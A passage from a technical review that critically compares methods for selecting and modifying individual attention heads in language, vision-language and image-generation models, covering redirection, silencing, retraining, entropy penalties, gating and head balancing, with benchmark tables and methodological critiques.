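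In the chosen heads, the method takes 60% of the attention on all sinks, including the first token, and divides it among the other image patches in proportion to their existing weights. For example, if a head has 0.50 of its weight on the first token, 0.05 on visual sinks, 0.35 on other patches and 0.10 on text, the weight on the other patches rises to 0.68. As with sink scaling, breadth over these patches stays the same while transfer from them rises, so if the method corrects anything, it corrects under-mixing in transfer.

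Kang and colleagues tested both which heads to choose and where to redirect the heads' attention in LLaVA-1.5-7B. The POPE benchmark consists of questions about whether objects are present in an image, and the other two benchmarks cover a range of visual tasks.

| Version | POPE (F1) | MME | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 85.9 | 1495.5 | 31.1 |
| All heads, attention moved to the image | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
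| Chosen heads, attention moved to the image | 86.5 | 1513.8 | 33.7 |
| Chosen heads, attention moved to text | 70.3 | 1497.3 | 26.7 |
| Chosen heads, attention moved to both | 86.2 | 1503.9 | 33.5 |

The text version, which serves as a control, takes the same attention from the sinks in the same heads but does much worse on POPE and MM-Vet than moving that attention to the image. The benefit therefore comes from where the attention goes and not just from weakening the sinks.

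The zeros for all heads mean that the model could no longer produce usable answers. This happens because the method can move most of a head's weight onto the image. If a head has 90% of its weight on the first token and 0.1% on image patches, the method raises the patches to 54%. A head that processes grammar would then write mostly image content. The 20% rule excludes these heads.

The all-heads version gets zeros at a strength of 60%, but some milder setting must do better and might even help, since at 0% it is the unmodified model, which scores 85.9. It is also unclear how much the second rule adds. To find out, Kang and colleagues would have to compare their chosen heads with random heads that pass the 20% rule.

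### Exaggerating the work of chosen heads in image generators

A diffusion model creates an image by starting with random noise and removing some of it at each step. Ahn, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Perturbation Guidance via Attention Head Selection*, changed the attention in single heads of Stable Diffusion 3. They replaced a head's attention map with the identity matrix, so that each position attends only to itself and the head mixes nothing. At each step, the model makes a normal prediction $\hat\epsilon$ and one with the perturbed heads, and the method moves away from the latter:

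$$\hat\epsilon_{\text{guided}} = \hat\epsilon + w\,(\hat\epsilon - \hat\epsilon_{\text{perturbed}})$$

The final result exaggerates what mixing in those heads contributed, even though the perturbation removes that mixing. If applying this method to a head improves the image, that head's mixing is worth amplifying.

Earlier methods perturbed whole layers, but Ahn and colleagues perturbed each head alone, generated images for 20 prompts and ranked the heads with a model that predicts human preferences. They then tested the best heads on 1,000 new prompts using FID, which compares generated images with real ones. Perturbing six of these heads worked about as well as perturbing the best whole layer, or better. They chose the best layer at each guidance strength $w$, which made the comparison fair to the whole-layer method, but that method perturbed about four times as many heads, and all of them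 fully.

Changing more heads can partly make up for a weaker change to each one, and vice versa. Ahn and colleagues also blended each chosen head's map with the identity matrix. Milder blends needed more heads to reach their best result, and a half-and-half blend in nine heads gave the best FID. A whole layer at half strength would have come closer to matching the six heads.

Ahn and colleagues found good heads in layers that performed badly as a whole, which counts against Auto-PASTA's shortcut, at least in image models. No layer supplied as much as 12% of the chosen heads. They also found that the best set isn't just the heads with the best individual scores. When they searched for heads that strengthen a visual style, they added three at a time, each time retesting the remaining heads together with those already chosen. One head produced only blurry, reddish images by itself, so a ranking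 of individual heads would have discarded it, but it gave good images a warmer tone when combined with heads chosen earlier.

### Silencing heads, with random heads for comparison

Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, included a comparison with random heads, which the other experiments lack. They studied how StarCoder2, a family of code models, completes Java programs. They used a vision model to convert each head's attention map into a short description, then clustered similar maps. A classifier used these groups to predict whether StarCoder2's next token would be correct, and was right 55% to 70% of the time, depending on the task.

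Katzy and colleagues gave each head an importance score for its influence on the classifier. A positive score meant that the head's pattern indicated a correct prediction, and a negative score an incorrect one. They then set the outputs of up to 800 heads to zero, choosing heads with the most positive, most negative or near-zero scores, or choosing at random. They tested each set on 1,000 predictions that the model had originally got right and 1,000 that it had got wrong.

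Silencing a few heads from either extreme improved accuracy. For predicting the end of a line, the largest net gain was 271 correct predictions out of 2,000, in the 15-billion-parameter model. For text strings, it was 112, in the 3-billion-parameter model. Chance can't explain the larger gain, because even if every prediction had changed at random, the standard deviation would be only 45. Silencing random or neutral heads gradually lowered accuracy. Silencing too many heads from the extremes made the model lose all its correct answers. In the 3-billion-parameter model, this happened after 100 to 400 heads, depending on the task and the sign of the score.

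The 13.6% improvement in the paper's abstract comes from the gain of 271 correct answers, but that gain depends on a test set where half the original answers are wrong. Suppose the change corrected 351 of the 1,000 wrong answers and made 80 of the 1,000 right ones wrong. At the same rates, a model that is normally right 80% of the time would gain only 0.6 points of accuracy.

It is also odd that silencing heads with positive scores helped as much as it did, because removing them should have done harm if they supported correct answers. The classifier evidently found heads that influence the model's answers without showing whether each one should be strengthened or weakened. Katzy and colleagues suggest that removing a few heads settles a competition between circuits that could each produce the answer, though they say this needs more research.

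### A failure in small models

In *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale*, Sadasivan (2026) tried to make two small models, Gemma 4 E2B and Qwen3.5-0.8B, express doubt appropriately or check their own work. Sadasivan compared the lengths of each head's output vectors on correct and incorrect answers, then scaled down the heads with the largest differences. The paper calls this "tempering", but it gates the heads' outputs and leaves the attention temperature unchanged.

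None of the five variants worked. In Gemma, damping the heads chosen for expressing doubt left that behaviour unchanged and lowered content quality by 7 points. Damping the heads chosen for self-checking moved the behaviour in the wrong direction. One variant in Qwen seemed to help, but both the behaviour and the content got worse in a rerun with a different random seed.

The fifth variant ranked Qwen's heads by the direction of their outputs instead of the length. The top heads appeared to separate right from wrong answers by more than 1.3 standard deviations, but their average outputs for the two groups pointed in almost the same direction, with cosine similarities of 0.96 or higher. The tiny difference looked large because it was measured along a direction in which the outputs hardly varied.

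Sadasivan didn't test random heads or all heads, so the failure is little evidence about whether selective changes work better than uniform ones. The study also covers only questions about cooking and models with at most 2.3 billion effective parameters. It does show that a strong statistical difference between heads can be useless for choosing where to intervene, and that a single successful run needs repeating.

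### Breadth, importance or chance

| Experiment | Basis for choosing heads | Same change in all heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Che and colleagues | Effect of patching the head | Not tested | Not tested |
| Zhang and colleagues | Performance when steering the head | Worse than no change | Not tested |
| Kang and colleagues | Where the head's attention goes | No usable answers | Not tested |
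| Ahn and colleagues | Image quality when perturbing the head | Whole layers only; six heads did about as well or better | Not tested |
| Katzy and colleagues | Importance to a classifier of attention maps | Not tested | Gradual decline |
| Sadasivan | Output on right and wrong answers | Not tested | Not tested |

None of these experiments chose heads by how broadly they attend. Kang and colleagues came closest, but their rule depends on which tokens a head attends to, so a head could pass it by attending to one patch or to a hundred. The gains therefore aren't evidence that unusually broad or narrow heads are the ones to correct.

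Choosing heads by importance worked better than choosing them at random in the one experiment that compared the two, but importance scores don't show what to change. The heads whose removal helped in StarCoder2 had scores of both signs, and Sadasivan's ranking ignored the sign. PASTA and the method of Ahn and colleagues avoid this problem by testing the planned change on each head and ranking the heads by the results. This is probably why their choices work so well, although it requires a separate test for every head and can still miss useful combinations, as the reddish head shows.

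Both failures of all-heads changes came from strong interventions at strengths that suited a subset of heads. They show that some heads tolerate a large change and others don't. They don't settle whether a gentle, well-tuned change to every head would work as well as changing a subset, though it seems to for emphasising instructions.

Katzy and colleagues would need the least extra work to add attention breadth to the comparison, because they have already collected every head's attention maps on texts of exactly 256 tokens. They could rank the same heads by entropy, silence equal numbers of the highest- and lowest-entropy heads, and compare the results with those from their random sets.

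## Retraining or regularising chosen heads

Retraining fits a head's mixing to the training text, so nobody has to guess the right γ or attention temperature. But training almost any weights on a text improves predictions of similar text. A gain from retraining chosen heads therefore supports the choice only if retraining the same number of other heads produces a smaller gain, preferably measured on text outside the training set.

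### Restarting collapsed heads in BLOOM

Engineers who shrink models often remove heads that attend mostly to an attention sink, because the model performs about as well without them. *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers* (Schallon, 2026) treats such heads as damaged and tries to repair them in BLOOM-1b7, a multilingual language model with 24 layers of 16 heads each.

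To find the damaged heads, Schallon ran a diagnostic text through the model and averaged each head's attention to the first token over all rows. A head averaging above 0.50 counted as collapsed, and one above 0.95 as dead. Of the 384 heads, 242 were healthy, 136 were collapsed, 3 were dead and 3 had unusually low entropy. Schallon considers the 0.50 threshold safe because most heads average either near 0 or above 0.8. Yet the paper lists nine heads, all at position 5 in their layers, with averages from 0.17 to 0.67. Lowering the threshold to 0.40 would relabel one of them, and raising it to 0.60 would relabel three.

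Most collapsed heads are at positions 9 to 15 in their layers, counting from 0. Schallon attributes the collapse to ALiBi's distance penalties and argues that they are steepest in these heads, but the paper's list of penalties shows the reverse. At a distance of 100 tokens, the penalty lowers an attention score by 70.7 in head 0 and by only 0.39 in head 15. A simpler explanation is that head 0 can hardly attend to a first token that far away, while head 15 can easily use it as a sink. If so, many of the "collapsed" heads may be working normally.

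The repair has four steps:

1. Replace the head's query, key and value weights with random numbers.
2. Set the head's slice of the output matrix to zero, so that it writes nothing at first.
3. Freeze all the other weights.
4. Train the head on a small collection of text.

Without the first step, 15 passes through the text revived no heads. Schallon repaired 108 heads in layers 5 to 22 in a first round, then the 39 heads that were still collapsed in a second.

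| Measure | Original | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy heads | 242 | 341 | 379 |
| Training perplexity | 16.99 | 15.13 | 15.10 |
| Perplexity on 12 other short texts | 21.45 | 27.52 | 28.76 |

By this count, 98.7% of the heads are now healthy, meaning they no longer attend mostly to the first token. But a head with random weights has little reason to favour that token either. If it attends evenly over 100 tokens, its average weight on the first token is 5%, so it would count as healthy before any training. The result therefore shows that training didn't push the heads back to the sink, but not how much function they recovered. To measure that, Schallon would have to remove the retrained heads and check whether the model now depends on them.

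Schallon's main evidence that the repaired heads work is that the repaired model still writes coherent text. The original model did too, so the text might have been coherent even if the repaired heads contributed nothing. Because of the training text, the repaired model also inserted web-page code into its answers and sometimes answered French prompts with Python.

A second run repeated the first round with about 541,000 tokens of general web text. All 108 heads again became healthy. Perplexity fell from 32.42 to 29.30 on other texts from the same source but rose from 21.45 to 29.59 on the 12 short texts. Schallon concludes that each repaired model specialises in its training material. Ordinary fine-tuning can also cause this specialisation, and Schallon gives no perplexity for training the same heads without restarting them, or for restarting random heads.

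The first round may also have been less selective than Schallon intended. The second round trained 40 million weights in 39 heads, or about a million per head. At that rate, the first round's 108 heads would have about 110 million weights, but the paper reports 302 million, close to the total for all 288 heads in those 18 layers. However, the 302 million may include frozen weights.

Even properly freezing the other weights doesn't confine the effects of retraining to the chosen heads, because later heads receive different vectors. Among about 200 heads at positions 0 to 8, which Schallon left alone, 76 changed their average attention to the first token by more than 0.05. Two healthy heads in layer 23 collapsed during the first round.

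### Restarting healthy heads as well

In an extended run, Schallon also restarted the 18 heads at position 5 in layers 5 to 22. Fourteen of them were healthy, so the run restarted 112 collapsed heads and 14 healthy ones in total.

Immediately after the restart, training perplexity was 19.25, compared with 16.99 for the original model. The restarted heads output nothing at that point, so the restart initially had the same effect as zero-ablating a third of the model's heads. The small rise suggests that most of them had contributed little. Perplexity then fell to 12.70 after 42 training steps, or at most 172,000 tokens. It was 13.90 at the end of the first pass through the text, and further training raised it above the original model's.

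Schallon concludes that even the healthy heads had settled into merely adequate patterns. If so, this weakens the case for treating only faulty heads, since a head labelled healthy might still benefit from retraining. But the run doesn't isolate the effect of retraining healthy heads, because four of the 18 added heads were collapsed, and retraining 18 more heads of any kind lets more weights adjust to the text. The comparison is also uneven, because 12.70 is the best result from many steps, whereas the 15.13 for the collapsed heads alone comes from the end of the third pass. Schallon tested only one set of added heads, with one random seed.

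Training perplexity couldn't settle the question even with better controls. In the first round of the original repair, training perplexity fell by 11% while perplexity on the 12 other texts rose by 28%. Schallon doesn't report perplexity on those texts for the extended run.

It isn't clear which text the perplexity of 12.70 was measured on. Schallon attributes the later rise in perplexity to the model memorising its small training collection, but memorising a text should lower perplexity on that text. The paper also describes the 12.70 and the 16.99 as results on "the same evaluation prompts", although the original model scored 21.45 on the 12 prompts the paper lists. The extended run is a good reason to include healthy heads as a control in future repairs, but it doesn't show that restarting them helps.

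### Steadfast and wavering heads

In *Where CoT Reasoning Commits*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2026) compared their chosen heads with random ones. They fine-tuned 30 heads at a time in LLaMA-2-7B-chat and Qwen3-8B, on multiple-choice questions that the models answer after writing out their reasoning.

They sorted heads by entropy, but over the answer options instead of over attention. At each step of the reasoning, they took a head's output $o$ and multiplied it by $W_U$, the matrix that the model uses to score possible next tokens. They kept only the scores for the answer letters:

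$$p_k = \frac{e^{(W_U o)_k}}{\sum_m e^{(W_U o)_m}}, \qquad H_{\text{options}} = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

A "steadfast" head has low entropy for most of the reasoning, so its output consistently favours one letter. A "wavering" head has persistently high entropy. Zhang, Deng and colleagues applied these criteria to 40 questions and, for each criterion, chose the 30 heads that met it most often.

A wavering head may attend narrowly, even putting all its weight on one word that has nothing to do with the answer letters. The length of its output also affects the entropy. If a head's output gives A a score of 4 and the other three letters 0, the entropy is 0.26 nats. Shrinking the output to a tenth of its length raises the entropy to 1.37, almost the maximum of 1.39, without any change in attention. An idle head that attends mostly to a sink token and produces a short output could therefore count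 as wavering.

The table shows accuracy on three datasets: CoT-Collection (mixed reasoning), AQUA-RAT (algebra) and ARC (science).

| Weights trained | LLaMA, CoT | LLaMA, AQUA | LLaMA, ARC | Qwen, CoT | Qwen, AQUA | Qwen, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.2 | 20.4 | 44.0 | 79.3 | 53.1 | 71.0 |
| All weights | 70.9 | 27.5 | 57.0 | 82.9 | 55.5 | 79.0 |
| LoRA | 67.2 | 18.8 | 59.1 | 85.7 | 61.4 | 79.0 |
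| 30 random heads | 66.4 | 22.9 | 55.6 | 84.5 | 59.9 | 79.3 |
| 30 steadfast heads | 65.9 | 24.4 | 48.0 | 82.2 | 59.4 | 77.0 |
| 30 wavering heads | 69.6 | 25.9 | 59.0 | 84.9 | 61.2 | 80.0 |

The wavering heads did better than the steadfast and random heads in all six columns. Their average lead over random heads was 3.2 points in LLaMA but only 0.8 in Qwen. Zhang, Deng and colleagues also drew three random sets of heads in LLaMA, and none did as well as the wavering heads on any dataset. That is encouraging, but three random sets can't give a p-value below 0.25 by the formula that Kadir and Sonntag use.

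The abstract's claim that 30 wavering heads recover over 98% of the performance of full fine-tuning also overstates how much the choice of heads matters. On CoT-Collection, LLaMA started at 54.2% and reached 69.6% with wavering heads and 70.9% with full fine-tuning. Wavering heads recovered 92% of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and random heads recovered 73%.

Another test used one dataset to choose the wavering heads and a different one to fine-tune them. They still beat random heads by 1.9 points on average in LLaMA, but by only 0.03 points in Qwen. The choice of heads for Qwen therefore seems to depend on the task, if it matters at all.

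LoRA comes closest to a uniform treatment, since it adjusts the query and value weights in every layer. In Qwen, LoRA and retraining the wavering heads both averaged 75.4% accuracy. In LLaMA, LoRA averaged 48.4% and retraining the wavering heads averaged 51.5%. But LoRA training changed only about 4 million weights in LLaMA, while the 30 heads contain 63 million, so a larger LoRA set-up might have closed the gap.

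Zhang, Deng and colleagues argue that steadfast heads are hard to train because they have already settled on an answer. Their formula for the gradient that reaches a head doesn't support this:

$$\nabla_\theta L = \Big(\frac{\partial z}{\partial \theta}\Big)^{\!\top} A^{\top}(p - e_y)$$

Here $p$ is the whole model's probabilities for the options, $e_y$ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others, and $z$ is the head's scores for the options. The error $p - e_y$ is the same for every head, however certain the head is. Any difference between heads must come from how strongly each head affects the final answer ($A$) or how easily training changes its scores. They did not estimate $A$.

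They found that fine-tuning lowered the option entropy of wavering heads by 0.098 on average and that of steadfast heads by only 0.012. But entropy can fall much further in heads chosen for high entropy than in heads that start near zero.

### An entropy target for each head

Instead of choosing heads to retrain, Jha and Reagen tried to control the breadth of every head while the model was training. They returned to the simplified GPT-2 model that had failed to train. Learned scaling of the feed-forward outputs fixed that, but many early heads remained very broad. For a head $h$ with average entropy $E_h$ on texts of $T$ tokens, they added a penalty to the training loss:

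$$\text{penalty}_h = \begin{cases} (E_h - \theta_h \ln T)^2 & \text{if } |E_h - \theta_h \ln T| > \gamma \ln T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Each head has its own learned parameter $\theta_h$, which sets its target entropy. Jha and Reagen set the tolerance $\gamma$ to 0.2, so with 128 tokens a head's entropy can differ from its target by up to 0.97 nats without a penalty. They wanted to prevent attention from spreading too widely, but the formula also penalises heads whose entropy falls too far below the target.

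Perplexity on computer code improved from 3.48 to 3.21, closing about a third of the gap with the ordinary model. *AERO* (Jha and Reagen, 2024) reports a similar improvement, from 3.54 to 3.25, after also removing six of the twelve feed-forward networks.

The paper does not show that separate targets matter, because it does not compare them with a single target for all heads. The penalised model also used a learned attention temperature for each head and position, which the comparison model lacked. These temperatures started at 0.01, which by the printed formula makes the initial scores 100 times as large. The temperatures alone could therefore have narrowed many heads and improved the predictions.

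After training, the targets differed widely between heads, which Jha and Reagen see as evidence that heads need individual targets. But $\theta_h$ appears only in the penalty, so if a head has an entropy of 4 nats and a target of 2.4, training can reduce the penalty by narrowing the head's attention or by raising the target. The learned targets may therefore reflect how broadly the heads already attend rather than how broadly they should.

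### Separate gates and shared gates

*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes the comparison that is missing for entropy targets. It trains 15-billion-parameter models from scratch and adds learned gates with values between 0 and 1. Each value depends on the token being updated, so a gate can reduce a head's transfer at one position and leave it almost unchanged at the next.

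The benchmark column gives the average of four tests, covering common sense, general knowledge, mathematics and Chinese exams.

| Gate on the heads' outputs | Added parameters | Perplexity | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6.026 | 61.3 |
| A number per dimension, shared by all heads | 201 million | 5.801 | 62.1 |
| A number per dimension, separate for each head | 201 million | 5.761 | 63.2 |
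| One number per head | 1.6 million | 5.792 | 62.9 |

The second and third rows differ only in whether the heads share a gate, so comparing them shows the effect of treating heads separately. The shared gate achieved 85% of the separate gates' perplexity improvement but only 45% of their benchmark improvement. Gates on the value vectors gave a similar result, with a perplexity of 5.867 when shared and 5.820 when separate. Separate gates helped in both positions, although most of the perplexity gain came from having a gate at all.

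The shared gate can still affect heads differently because they train along with it. One head can learn to put its content in dimensions that the gate leaves open, while another uses dimensions that it closes. Applying a single gate value to all heads and dimensions would be a stricter comparison, but Qiu and colleagues list no such variant.

Gates also reduced the average attention to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. This fits the idea that a sink acts as a gate. It also shows why less attention to the first token, which Schallon treats as a sign of recovery, doesn't necessarily mean that a head passes on more.

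### Balancing heads and exempting the most active

*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* proposes a remedy for head collapse, in which a few heads do most of the work. It measures a head's activity $a_h$ by the average share of attention that doesn't go to the sink, or by the average gate value in models with gates. A penalty then discourages differences between the $N$ heads of each layer:

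$$\text{penalty} = \lambda \sum_{\text{layers}} N \left(\frac{\text{standard deviation of } a_h}{\text{mean of } a_h}\right)^2$$

For new models, the penalty covers all heads. In the paper's experiments, it raised the average score on ten benchmarks by 0.15 to 1.40 points in all nine combinations of three model sizes and three attention types. Uniform balancing can therefore work when the heads have not yet specialised.

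In a finished model, Qwen3-8B, the same penalty made nearly all the heads highly active, which the paper calls "head pinning". Suppose the activities of four heads are 0.9, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. The penalty disappears whether all four settle at 0.2 or at 0.9. Weakening the first head would harm predictions that depend on it, so training strengthens the others instead, and they transfer more information whether or not it is useful.

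For finished models, the paper therefore exempts the most active heads in each layer and balances only the rest. In the example, the three quieter heads are already equal, so the penalty changes nothing. The next table compares LoRA fine-tuning with and without this selective penalty, using averages over six reasoning tests and six long-text tests.

| Model | Reasoning, without | Reasoning, with | Long texts, without | Long texts, with |
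|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 74.73 | 75.24 | 51.46 | 52.75 |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.31 | 76.01 | 50.67 | 55.38 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 56.50 | 58.97 | 40.51 | 43.98 |

All six averages improved, though half of LLaMA's gain in reasoning came from one test, ProcessBench, where its score rose from 23.63 to 31.14. These results support the selective penalty over no penalty. The paper compares the selective penalty with balancing all heads using only maps of head activity, not accuracy scores, so it doesn't measure the benefit of exempting some heads.

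The method also exempts heads according to how active they are, not whether that activity suits their function. If one of the most active heads transfers too much, the method will not correct it.
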